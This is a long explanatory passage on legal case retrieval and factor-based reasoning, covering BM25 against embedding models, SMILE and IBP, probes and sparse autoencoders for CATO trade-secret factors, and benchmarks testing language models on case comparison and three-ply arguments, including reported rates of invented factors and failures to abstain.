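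Training also ruined some of the models. One version of Qwen3-Embedding fell from 36 percent to 3. Premasiri and Ranasinghe used the same settings for every model, with only four queries in each training step, and these settings presumably did not suit all of them. (One trained model supposedly found the right paragraph within the first 10 results 79 percent of the time and within the first 20 only 76 percent. That is impossible, so at least one figure is wrong.)

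When Premasiri and Ranasinghe added the neighbouring paragraphs to each text, every untrained model got worse at ranking the right one first. The extra context brought in more topics. After training, several models did better with the neighbours than without them, so the extra text contains useful information that a trained network can use. There is no BM25 score for these cases, but the rest of the evidence suggests that it would have been hard to beat without training.

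### Did adding legal elements help?

ReaKase-8B was an attempt to put more of the law into the embedding. Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5, summarise the facts of each case in 50 words and explain in about 100 words how the court got from the facts and disputed issues to its decision. They also extracted the sentences that discuss those issues, and added simple relations between the people and events in the case, such as "claimant, filed, an appeal". The network turned all this, rather than the raw judgment, into an embedding.

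They tested it on Canadian cases from two years of COLIEE, an international competition in legal retrieval. These are the mean average precision scores, in percent:

| Method | COLIEE 2022 | COLIEE 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the underlying model | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| After training, without relations or reasoning | 48.5 | 43.8 |
| ReaKase-8B in full | 50.6 | 46.9 |

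The full system performs far better than BM25 and its own underlying model. Most of the improvement came from the contrastive training, perhaps helped by the shorter and tidier input. The relations and the written reasoning added two or three points. Much of the improvement was also in the order of the results. On the 2022 cases, the share of relevant cases among the first five rose only from 21.6 percent with the underlying model to 24.7 percent with the full system.

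Tang and colleagues give one example in which the reasoning changed which case the system retrieved. Canada had found a man inadmissible because of his membership in an organisation, and he argued that he had acted under duress. With the reasoning, the system retrieved another immigration case decided on the issue of duress, while without it the system retrieved a case under the same section of the statute that was decided on unfair procedure. The pump maker needed this kind of correction, but a single example chosen by the developers is weak evidence that it happens often.

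A practical problem is that both the reasoning and the issue sentences come from the query case's own judgment. Tang and colleagues picked out the issue sentences by looking for the placeholders that mark where the judge had cited something. A lawyer with an undecided case has neither the reasoning nor these sentences, so the test, like IBP's use of coded factors, depends on work the court has already done.

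### Why do the results disagree?

The benchmarks do not all define relevance the same way. In COLIEE, a case is relevant if the query case cites it. A citation is good evidence that a judge found a precedent worth mentioning, and researchers can collect thousands of citations without paying anyone to read the cases. But the label does not record why the judge cited the case. She may have followed it, distinguished it or mentioned it in passing. In the duress example, the pair counts as relevant even though the man lost and the applicant in the cited case won.

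Citations are also an incomplete record of relevance. Premasiri and Ranasinghe point out that a paragraph nobody cited may be just as relevant as the one the judge chose. Retrieving the uncited paragraph doesn't raise a program's score.

Mori and colleagues also warn that BM25's good results may overstate how well word matching would work for practising lawyers, because the labels come from citations. A judge who cites a paragraph often quotes or paraphrases it, so the query already contains words from the right answer. The European court does this more than most because it repeats set formulas. Practising lawyers rarely search with a quotation from the case they hope to find.

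Chinese judgments lack such citations, so Li and colleagues asked experts in criminal law to judge relevance. The experts compared each pair of cases on the penalty, the procedure and how the law characterises the conduct. Their assessments are closer than citations to a considered opinion about likeness. They suit a system in which judges consult similar cases to keep their decisions consistent, but they don't show which party a similarity helps, which an American trade secret lawyer would want to know.

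The experts could not read 55,192 cases for each of 800 queries, so they graded only the cases that programs had selected. Any relevant case that the programs missed has no grade. For the first version of the benchmark, all three programs matched words, which could favour BM25 in later tests. For the second version, Li and colleagues added dense retrieval and a comparison of the statutory articles that each case applies. BM25 did well against the embedding models on that version, so the selection method is unlikely to fully explain BM25's results.

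Novotna and Harasta had to rely on a third kind of label, the keywords that staff at the Czech Constitutional Court assign to decisions from a list of 713. The staff change over time, there are few formal rules, and a typical decision has only three keywords. They estimate that two decisions from a typical year have about a 93 percent chance of sharing no keywords. This estimate assumes that keywords are chosen independently, which fits unrelated decisions better than similar ones. A low score on this benchmark may therefore be due as much to the keywords as to the search.

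On the looser of two standards of overlap, 26 percent of the first ten results from a general OpenAI model were relevant, compared with 11 percent for the better version of a BERT model that Novotna and Harasta had trained on the court's own decisions. They trained it only to fill in missing words, without examples of which decisions were alike. Training on a lot of legal text does not seem to be enough for a network to group cases as a lawyer would. In the European experiment, where training used pairs, a small amount of suitable data improved the results considerably.

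Text length explains less than one might expect. BM25 did worst relative to the new models on the long Indian judgments, although it should do best on whole judgments if a single embedding blurs long documents. A query of nearly 7,000 words may be a problem for BM25 too, since most of those words are unrelated to any particular case the judge cited.

### Putting the legal principle into the query

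*SG-LegalCite* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a search based on facts alone will return cases that look alike but rest on a different doctrine. For example, English and Singapore courts use different tests to decide whether there was a duty of care in negligence cases, so an English case with matching facts may be little help in Singapore.

The benchmark covers 8,523 judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court. A language model summarized the facts in two or three sentences, in the style of a lawyer describing a client's problem to a colleague. For each citation, it also extracted the principle for which the court had cited the case. Each model tested then had to find the cited case among 1,000 candidates, the other 999 chosen at random. The best model, SaulLM-7B, ranked the right case first for 5.9 percent of queries when trained on facts alone, and for 24.4 percent when both the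 training and the queries included the principle.

BM25 scored only 0.6 percent with the facts and 2.0 percent with the principle. The summaries average 45 tokens and contain phrases such as "my client", so they share few rare words with a judgment. In the European test, by contrast, the court's own formulas appeared in both texts. This difference largely explains why BM25 ranked near the top in that test and near the bottom in this one.

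Lee and colleagues found that adding the principle to the query helped more than adding a similar amount of ordinary text from around the citation, so the gain did not come only from a longer query. They scored each query by the reciprocal of the right case's rank (1 for first place, 0.25 for fourth) and multiplied the average by 100. SaulLM-7B scored 13.0 with the facts alone, 18.9 with the surrounding text and 38.2 with the principle. Three legal experts rated the quality of a sample of the extracted principles at an average of only 3.2 out of 5, so better principles might have helped even more.

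But the principle came from the judgment that cited the case. A lawyer with a new dispute, such as the shopper's over contaminated artichokes, may not know the principle yet. Lee and colleagues tested having a language model guess the principle from the facts. On a sample of 50 cases, SaulLM-7B scored 17.1 with the facts alone, 21.9 with the guessed principle and 49.5 with the principle from the judgment. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a lawyer gets most of the benefit only if she already knows which principle she needs.

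## Can a machine find the factors in the text of a case?

A program that could read cases and list their factors would let lawyers search as many cases as dense retrieval covers and still see which features make two cases alike. Ashley's group in Pittsburgh began work on such a program in the 1990s.

### SMILE

*Using machine learning for assigning indices to textual cases* (1997) reports preliminary work on training a program to assign CATO's factors to full court opinions. Opinions are difficult to use for this because judges mix the facts with the history of the lawsuit, quote at length from other sources and discuss what would follow if the facts were different. They also report rulings in precedents much as they report their own, so a sentence about poor security may concern the plaintiff in an earlier case.

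SMILE (SMart Index LEarner), which Brüninghaus and Ashley built later, instead took squibs, or short case summaries, as input. Bench-Capon notes that the squibs used the language of the decisions but contained no phrases about the outcome, so SMILE could not take the result directly from the wording.

People first marked which sentences in a set of squibs showed a particular factor. For a new sentence, the best version of SMILE found the most similar marked sentences and copied their factors, a method called nearest-neighbour classification. So finding factors also depended on measuring the similarity between texts, and a simple measure can give a high score to two sentences that show opposing factors. "The plaintiff took security measures" shows F6, which favours the plaintiff. "The plaintiff took no security measures" shows F19, which favours the defendant. The two sentences share five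 words and differ by one, so their cosine similarity based on word counts is 5/√30, or about 0.91.

Brüninghaus and Ashley tried three ways of representing a sentence. The first used the original words. The second replaced names with roles, so that "Marson hired a USM employee" would become "the defendant hired the plaintiff's employee" and could match a sentence about two other companies. The third also used grammar to record who did what. Recording this matters because F1 requires the plaintiff to have disclosed information to the defendant, and a sentence about a disclosure in the other direction can use the same words. Roles and grammar together gave the best results. In the main experiments, however, the developers replaced the names by hand so that errors by an automatic replacement program would not affect the comparison, and SMILE would probably have done a little worse without this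 help.

IBP was right in about 91 percent of cases when experts supplied the factors. When SMILE supplied them, IBP's performance was "much closer to 70%", according to Bench-Capon. The loss of about 20 percentage points comes entirely from how SMILE identified the factors, since the reasoning afterwards was the same.

One misread sentence can reverse a prediction. Suppose a plaintiff's only factor on the issue of secrecy is F6, and the program reports F19 instead. Every factor on that issue now favours the defendant, so IBP predicts that the plaintiff loses the issue and therefore the case. Some other errors are harmless. If the program overlooked the valve competitor's knowledge that the design was confidential (F21), the company would still win the issue of a confidential relationship by default.

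Some of SMILE's errors were also unavoidable. In *Surgidev v. Eye Technology*, the opinion indicates that the employees being sued had signed nondisclosure agreements, but the squib did not mention that the employees were defendants, so nobody could have worked out from the squib alone that the defendants had agreed to keep the secret.

### Prompting a language model

SMILE needed marked examples of a factor before it could find that factor. A large language model can start from a written definition, which an analyst puts in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The early attempts at legal annotation that Zhang and Ashley cite include two from 2023. Jaromir Savelka and Ashley used models "zero-shot" (with instructions but no worked examples), and Gray and colleagues looked for legally relevant factors.

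Gray and colleagues also had a model help human annotators, according to a summary in *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025). The cases concerned drivers whom American police had stopped and then suspected of carrying drugs. GPT-3.5 received the annotation instructions and dozens of correctly annotated examples, then suggested which factor, if any, each sentence of the court opinions contained. Experts who worked from these suggestions were faster, and their results were no worse. They also did not rely completely on the model. Such reliance was a danger because a person who checks a plausible suggestion may read less carefully than one who annotates without suggestions.

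This is a more modest use of a model than SMILE's, because an expert still reads every sentence. The method lowers the cost of each case, but processing millions of cases would still be too expensive. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. The same paper describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 used annotation guidelines to label court-opinion sentences that explain legal concepts, a task that normally requires a specialist.

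### Copying labels from similar documents

Prompting gets expensive when there are many documents and many possible labels. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2026), in *Retrieval-Based Multi-Label Legal Annotation*, returned to nearest neighbours, with modern embeddings in place of SMILE's hand-built representations. Their program embeds the documents and the label descriptions with a ready-made network, without retraining it. It then labels a new document according to which of these embeddings are closest to the document's own. If the list of labels changes, the program only has to recompute embeddings and rebuild its index.

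They tested the method on three collections. Two contain cases from the European Court of Human Rights, labelled with articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. The labels in ECtHR-A are the articles that the court found violated, and those in ECtHR-B are the articles that the applicant relied on. The third collection, EUR-Lex, contains European Union laws labelled from a set of 100 subject headings.

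The scores are F1 scores, which have nothing to do with CATO's factor F1. Precision *P* is the share of assigned labels that are correct, recall *R* is the share of correct labels that the program assigned, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A program that assigns every label to everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and this formula gives it a low score. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so the common ones dominate. Macro-F1 computes a score for each label and averages them, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. (The table multiplies the scores by 100.)

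| Collection and measure | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EUR-Lex, macro-F1 | GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 40.41 |
| EUR-Lex, macro-F1 | Retrieval with a Qwen 8B model | 49.12 |
| ECtHR-A, micro-F1, 100 training cases | Legal-BERT, adapted to long texts | 27.87 |
| ECtHR-A, micro-F1, 100 training cases | Retrieval | 48.29 |
| ECtHR-A, micro-F1, best retrieval score | Retrieval | 72.34 |
| ECtHR-B, micro-F1, best retrieval score | Retrieval | 77.02 |

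Retrieval did better than the other two methods in these comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it needed 20 to 30 times less computing than training a network for the task. The result with 100 training cases is the most relevant to a field like trade secret law, where experts have coded few cases. But a micro-F1 of 48 is far below what IBP would need, if its results with SMILE are a guide.

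GPT-5.2 also made up labels for between 0.12 and 0.9 percent of the test documents. Retrieval cannot do this, because it only assigns labels from a fixed list. It can still assign the wrong ones, which are harder to catch than made-up labels because a simple check against the list won't find them. It can also miss correct labels. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that SBERT's 32-label shortlists for European Union laws contained only 31.2 percent of the correct labels.

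None of the three collections is labelled with CATO's factors. A violated article is close to the outcome of a case, and a subject heading describes what a law is about, so neither favours one party the way a factor does. Embeddings of whole documents are fairly good at capturing what a text is about, so they probably work better for subject headings than for factors that rest on one sentence. In the pump example from the previous section, the nearest neighbour of a case with a nondisclosure agreement was a case without one, so copying the neighbour's labels would have left out the agreement, which was the decisive fact.

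### What is left for the experts?

These methods reduce the work of marking where each factor appears in a case. Other researchers have extended a small amount of expert annotation to many cases. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) mentions a project in which Karl Branting and colleagues used a projection method to build a collection of about 16,000 annotated cases.

Someone still has to decide what the factors are, and a statute may be little help. Westermann and Benyekhlef describe how experts working on JusticeBot, a tool for landlords and tenants in Quebec, read decisions to find the steps that judges really follow. In disputes about bedbugs, judges asked whether the landlord had responded quickly and whether the tenant had cooperated, though the legislation mentions neither. A program that searched for the statutory criteria would not have looked for these facts. The chosen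 factors may also be poor ones. In an earlier project on landlord and tenant disputes, a learning program had trouble predicting new cases from the factors that annotators had marked.

An expert also has to decide what counts as an instance of a factor. In Quebec, a landlord can end a lease if the tenant is "frequently late" with the rent and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result. JusticeBot shows its users that one judge thought seven late payments in 12 months were frequent, and that two in three months were not. The second tenant was late at a higher rate, so rate alone cannot have decided the question. Presumably three months were too few to establish a habit. Even if a language model extracted all four numbers correctly, they would not be enough to determine which tenant was "frequently late". JusticeBot's users make that judgment themselves after reading summaries of past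 cases.

Disputed facts are a further problem, because a lawyer with a current case works from a complaint, an answer and perhaps some witness statements rather than a court opinion. If the valve company says that its competitor knew the design was confidential and the competitor denies it, a program will find F21 in one document and its opposite in the other. It will have read both documents correctly, but which account the court accepts will depend on evidence and the burden of proof.

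### Looking for factors inside a model

When a language model labels a sentence correctly, the label does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may have recognised that a buyer could learn the secret by inspecting the product, or it may have reacted to familiar words. Zhang and Ashley therefore examined three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, to see whether the models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, contain information about each of CATO's 26 factors.

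Real opinions contain several factors, so the two researchers had another language model write passages of two to four sentences, each meant to show one factor. A second model checked every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if the checks confirmed its intended factor and any other factor in it followed from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor (217 to 324 per factor) and 901 with none. In a blind check of 220 passages, a human agreed with the models' labels on 217.

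That rate of agreement is high, but it doesn't measure how well language models annotate cases, because the passages were short and written on request, and the ambiguous ones had probably been filtered out before the human saw any.

Each model processes text in a stack of layers. Zhang and Ashley took the activations at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the stack, and averaged them over all the tokens in a passage except the first. The result is a single list of numbers, **h**, much like an embedding. They then trained a linear probe for each factor. A probe is a simple classifier that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

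probability that the factor is present = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* but leaves the language model unchanged. Zhang and Ashley trained the probes on 3,932 passages and tested them on the other 3,961.

They measured success by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it. Suppose two passages with F16 score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without it score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The passage with F16 scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

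On the best of the three layers, every factor in every model reached an AUC of at least 0.998, so a weighted sum is enough to extract the information about each factor.

But this does not show that the models have a concept of, say, reverse engineering. Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier without a language model, using only counts of words and adjacent word pairs, weighted by rarity, and its AUC was nearly perfect too. They acknowledge that the probes therefore cannot separate a factor from the wording that expresses it.

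Four sample passages in the paper illustrate F19 (no security measures) in different industries and styles, and three of them contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". If the test passages repeat phrases from the training passages in this way, counting words is a good strategy. The fourth sample is supposed to come from a complaint, but it says the plaintiff took no steps to limit which employees could view the process, which a real plaintiff would hardly put in her own complaint. A lawyer might also object that a company with an open shared drive could still have had locked doors and nondisclosure agreements, in which case F19 would be the wrong label. These are not serious faults in a first controlled study, but they do mean that the passages are much easier than real cases.

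### One feature out of thousands

A probe on the full activations uses every number at once, so it is hard to see what it has picked up. Zhang and Ashley next tried to find a few inspectable signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

**h** ≈ **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *aₙ***d***ₙ*.

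Each direction **d** is called a feature, and its strength *a* measures how active it is for a given token. The network is "sparse" because nearly all the strengths are zero. The dictionaries for the Qwen models have 32,768 and 65,536 features, of which only 100 are active for any token. The one for Gemma has 16,384. The autoencoder learns its features without labels for what they should represent. Zhang and Ashley used published autoencoders without modifying them.

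For each factor, they ranked the features by how well each one separated the training passages and built new classifiers from the best feature or the best five. The table gives the average test AUC over the 26 factors at the middle layer.

| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

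Single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00 at the best layer for each factor. Deception (F26) was the easiest to detect, scoring at least 0.999 in all three models. The use of restricted materials (F14) had the lowest score, 0.861 in Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because the factor combines a restriction on the materials with the defendant's use of them. Using five features instead of one raised that score to 0.970. Zhang and Ashley picked the best layer using the test passages, which inflates the results slightly, but the next-best layer typically scored only 0.011 lower.

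The choice of features was also fairly stable. When the training passages for Qwen3-8B were resampled, 22 of the 26 factors kept mostly the same five features. For each of the other four, the five features came from a pool of eight or nine, and the classifiers performed about as well whichever five they used.

A single feature out of tens of thousands picks out a factor's passages strikingly well, given that nobody built the dictionaries with trade secrets in mind. But random features are easy to beat. Comparing the feature with the best single word or word pair would have been a harder test. The phrase "noncompetition agreement" alone presumably identifies most of the F13 passages, and a feature that responds to it would have a high AUC without representing anything a lawyer would call a factor.

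A readout can also have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because any given factor is absent from most passages. On average, a factor is present in about 135 test passages and absent from some 3,800. Suppose a readout flags 90 percent of the passages with the factor and 10 percent of those without it, which could go with an AUC of about 0.96. It would flag about 120 passages correctly and 380 wrongly, so about three out of four flags would be errors. Zhang and Ashley suggest that later studies also report precision and recall.

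### "Could be" and "was"

In Qwen3-1.7B, the best feature for F16 (others could reverse engineer the information) was also the best feature for F25 (the defendant did reverse engineer it). Zhang and Ashley suggest that the feature responds to both questions about reverse engineering. The other two models had separate features for these factors, but each had a single feature for both F24 (the information was available elsewhere) and F27 (the information was disclosed in a public forum).

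The difference between F16 and F25 matters in law. If a program recorded F25 instead of the weak factor F16 in the valve company's case, IBP would decide both use and improper means for the competitor, assuming that F25 is not also a weak factor. IBP's prediction would then change from a win for the company to a loss. The program would also have recorded, without any evidence, that the competitor did the work himself.

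The AUC of the shared feature doesn't show whether it can tell F16 from F25. When Zhang and Ashley tested features for F16, they left out passages with factors that imply F16. These presumably include the F25 passages, since anything that someone has reverse engineered can be reverse engineered. In the test for F25, the F16 passages did count, but they made up only about 3.5 percent of the negative examples. The feature's AUC for F25 was 0.951, and it could have been as high as 0.965 even if the feature had ranked every F16 passage above every F25 passage.

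The probe on the full activations does better. Its AUC of 0.998 means that it ranks about 0.2 percent of all pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of those errors involved an F16 passage, it would still have ranked more than nine in ten of the F16 and F25 pairs correctly. So the smallest model's activations contain the distinction, at least for passages like these, though its best single feature may not.

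Zhang and Ashley propose a more direct test, using pairs of passages whose legal facts differ but whose wording is as similar as possible. One passage could describe security measures that the plaintiff took, and the other the same measures taken by someone else. Counting words would be much less useful for telling the passages apart, so a probe that still succeeded would have found something closer to the factor itself.

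### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe shows that someone can extract a piece of information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by suppressing the feature for security measures and checking whether the model then leaves them out of its summary of a case, or stops treating them as a difference between two cases. Zhang and Ashley list such experiments as future work. The 78 features they report, one for each factor in each model, would be a natural place to start.

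A probe can read a factor perfectly from a case's vector even when that factor has little effect on the similarity score. In the pump example, a probe could read the nondisclosure agreement off the third coordinate with an AUC of 1, yet cosine similarity ranked the wrong case first. If that coordinate's values shrank from 1 and −1 to 0.01 and −0.01, its AUC would still be 1, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but it would have almost no effect on the cosine.

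An embedding could therefore contain all 26 factors and still rank cases mainly by industry. Zhang and Ashley did not compare cases with one another or measure what determines a similarity score. They also studied general language models, while retrieval systems use networks trained further on pairs of texts, and that training may increase or decrease a factor's effect on the score. A developer could test a factor's effect in an actual retrieval system by changing one sentence in a query, from "the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement" to "the defendant refused to sign", and checking whether the top-ranked precedents change.

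## Can language models carry out the comparison themselves?

Once someone has listed the factors in two cases, CATO's rules determine which differences matter. A language model might be able to apply those rules, which would make a separate program unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested six models from mid-2025 on this, giving them each case as a list of factors so that they did not have to find the factors in a text.

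### Three tasks with a known answer

A generator made up pairs of cases from CATO's 26 factors. Each pair had a current case and a precedent with a known winner, and each case had four factors. An ordinary program, the symbolic solver, applied the rules to every pair and produced the answer key. There were 253 items for each of three tasks:

1. List every distinction between the two cases. The model knows which side each factor favours, so it only has to compare two short lists.
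2. Take one distinction and work out whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay it. The model also receives CATO's factor hierarchy, written out as text, with its strong and weak links.
3. Find all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. This combines the first two tasks.

The table gives the percentage of items each model got right, with no partial credit. On the first and third tasks, the model's list has to match the answer key exactly, so a list with one missing or extra factor counts as wrong.

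| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.09 | 23.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.77 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100 | 78.66 | 33.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.08 | 22.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.82 | 11.46 |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 100 | 30.04 | 0.00 |

The first five are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The last is a version of Qwen3 without that training, and it got no items right on the third task.

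### One missed path

Zhang and colleagues reproduce part of the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one item of the third task. The defendant had won the precedent, and there were four distinctions. Two were defendant's factors found only in the precedent: information about customers (F11) and disclosure in a public forum (F27). The other two were plaintiff's factors found only in the current case: a unique product (F15) and identical products (F18).

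The model found all four. It then had to determine whether the defendant could downplay F18 by showing that the earlier plaintiff had support for the same conclusion and lost anyway. F18 supports issue I112 and, through it, issue I110. The model found that nothing in the precedent supported I112 and inferred that nothing supported I110 either. But the precedent also contained F22 (invasive techniques), which strongly supports I110 by a different route. The defendant can therefore downplay F18, and the model was wrong to classify it as significant.

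This is a clear error under the rules in the prompt, but a lawyer might not object much. I110 is presumably the issue of improper means. The defendant would reply that the earlier plaintiff could prove spying, so it hardly matters that this one can prove copying. CATO's rules of thumb excluded most parallels this broad, but the benchmark's prompt allows them.

The paper is inconsistent about which case should contain the downplaying factor. According to the appendix, it must be in the current case, even when the distinction is in that case too. According to the prompt, it must be in the other case, as it is in the F22 example. The prompt's version makes better legal sense, because a second strength in the plaintiff's case should not make her first one matter less. If the answer key followed the appendix anywhere, models that followed the prompt would have lost marks there.

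### How much of the drop is due to the scoring?

A model can judge single distinctions quite well and still rarely get a whole list right. The item above had four distinctions. If a model judges each one as accurately as it did on Task 2, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all four right is its Task 2 score raised to the fourth power.

| Model | Task 2 | Expected on Task 3 | Actual on Task 3 |
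|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 72% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 79% | 38% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 18% | 11% |

Strict scoring explains nearly all of the drop for Qwen3, but not for GPT-5. On that basis alone, GPT-5 should have scored about 52 percent even with eight distinctions, the most that two four-factor cases can have. It seems to have had trouble with several distinctions at once, unless the generator made the third task's items harder in some other way. Partial credit for each factor would help tell these explanations apart.

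The second task's scores are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, each item requires two answers, one about emphasising the distinction and one about downplaying it, and both must be right. But under the printed prompt, the model only has to answer true or false on whether the distinction is significant. If the models were tested with that prompt, random guessing would score about 50 percent, which makes Gemini 2.5 Flash's 65 percent look rather weak.

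Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the models usually produced more reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer for wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the models fall into unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that harder items take longer and also produce more errors.

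### What about later models?

The five reasoning models are all more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones on these three tasks. The results show what models could do in mid-2025, and current models may do much better. A model that can run code could also turn the rules into a short program, much like the one that produced the answer key.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 newer models on related tasks, using 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions. Many struggled to pick the relevant precedents from a list, and they often failed to notice when a statement left out something legally essential. The benchmark does not test whether models can compare factors, so it cannot show whether the third task has become easier.

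*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) is closer to the subject, although it concerns fictional refund, warranty and claim requests rather than lawsuits. Models decided requests under written policies after seeing similar past cases. On close calls, the recorded outcomes of those cases shifted decisions towards the same outcome. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shift was tens of percentage points when the past cases were close variants of the request. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past cases shifted decisions in the opposite direction.

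A model that relies on recorded outcomes can repeat a past mistake. CATO also depends on correct records of who won, but a lawyer can see which precedent an argument uses and look up the result.

### Writing a three-ply argument

In a different test in 2025, Gray, Zhang and Ashley prompted language models to write three-ply arguments from lists of factors, and people evaluated the results. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, the arguments had a coherent structure, but the models could invent factors or argue when the cases gave no basis for an argument.

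The follow-up study replaced the human evaluators with an automated pipeline. Each of eight models received a current case and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. The model first had to cite one precedent for the plaintiff. It then had to respond for the defendant by distinguishing that precedent and citing the other, and finally reply for the plaintiff by distinguishing the second precedent. GPT-4.1 extracted the factors that each argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared them with the original lists.

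The table covers 30 sets of cases in which both sides could make an argument and 30 in which the current case shared no factor with either precedent. In the second group, the correct response was to state that there were no shared factors and stop there.

| Model | Invented factors per 100 given | Given factors used | Stopped when nothing was shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85% | 87% |
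| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 8.3 | 61% | 57% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 3.0 | 54% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 8.6 | 73% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.6 | 78% | 3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.6 | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.6 | 65% | 0% |

An "invented" factor here is one attributed to a case that lacks it, even if another case has it. For example, GPT-4o generated an argument that the defendant in a precedent knew the information was confidential (F21), a factor not listed for that precedent. A lawyer who made the same claim would be misdescribing the precedent to the court.

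With about 36 factors in each set, GPT-4o made roughly one such error in every eight arguments, and the DeepSeek model made about three per argument. The measure favors models that cite few factors, because it divides the errors by the number of factors supplied rather than the number cited. GPT-4o-mini's figure of 3.1 looks low, but about 7 percent of the few factors it cited were wrong.

A good argument does not need to use every factor. HYPO would not have distinguished a precedent by pointing to a difference that helped its opponent. But the models also left out factors that mattered. In one argument for the plaintiff, Llama-3-8B cited a precedent but failed to mention that in both cases a former employee had brought the plaintiff's development information along (F7).

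In another test, the researchers swapped the order of the precedents, so the models had to work out which one helped which side. The share of factors GPT-4o used fell from 85 to 77 percent, and its invented factors rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per 100.

### When there is nothing to argue

HYPO could not argue from a precedent that shared nothing with the current case, because its claims lattice left such precedents out. The eight language models had explicit instructions to stop in that situation, but three never did. The DeepSeek model included the condition for stopping in its reasoning, but then claimed that the two cases shared security measures (F6) and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21), though they had no factor in common.

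Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to fix this by having models check each other's work. For each ply, one model writes a draft. A second, the Factor Analyst, compares the draft with the factor lists, reports unsupported claims and signals the program to stop if the cases provide no basis for an argument. A third, the Argument Polisher, suggests improvements. The first model can then revise its draft once, and the other two check it again.

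They tested four models on 90 sets of cases of each kind, with four to six factors per case. The table compares this reflective method with a single model that writes the whole argument in one go.

| Model | Factors used, single | Factors used, reflective | Stopped when nothing was shared, single | Stopped when nothing was shared, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 90% | 0% | 13% |
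| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 89% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 93% | 94% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90% | 97% | 0% | 42% |

The method also reduced invented factors where the cases shared no factors, for instance from 12.4 to 5.4 per 100 with GPT-4o. It does not seem to have done this by stopping every argument. An argument that stopped early would use none of the factors, and usage was high, so few arguable cases can have been stopped by mistake.

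But GPT-4o still argued in 87 percent of the cases with nothing in common. In the earlier study it had abstained in 87 percent of such cases, and here, working alone, it never did. Adding instructions about when to abstain to the single model's prompt did not help GPT-4o at all. The two studies used different prompts and different numbers of factors, and one of those differences must have mattered a great deal. How often a model abstains in one setup is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

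The reflective method did much better on a third group of cases, in which the winners of the precedents did not match the sides that were supposed to cite them. It stopped in 73 to 92 percent of these, while the single models almost never did. But stopping was not clearly right. In the paper's example, the current plaintiff has a nondisclosure agreement that does not specify what is confidential (F5), which favours the defendant. The plaintiff in one of the precedents won despite F5, so HYPO or CATO could have cited that case to argue that the weakness is not fatal.

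### Dividing the work

Checking whether two lists share an item takes one line of code, so it makes sense to use language models only for reading and writing. A model can read the cases and list their factors, a program can compare the lists using explicit rules, and a model can then put the result into prose.

For the valve company, the first model would have to find F10, F12, F16 and F21 in the documents. The program would then work out the same distinctions and replies as in the CATO example, and the second model would write them up as an argument.

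SMILE and IBP already combined the first two parts, though with a much weaker reader. Two more recent experiments used language models.

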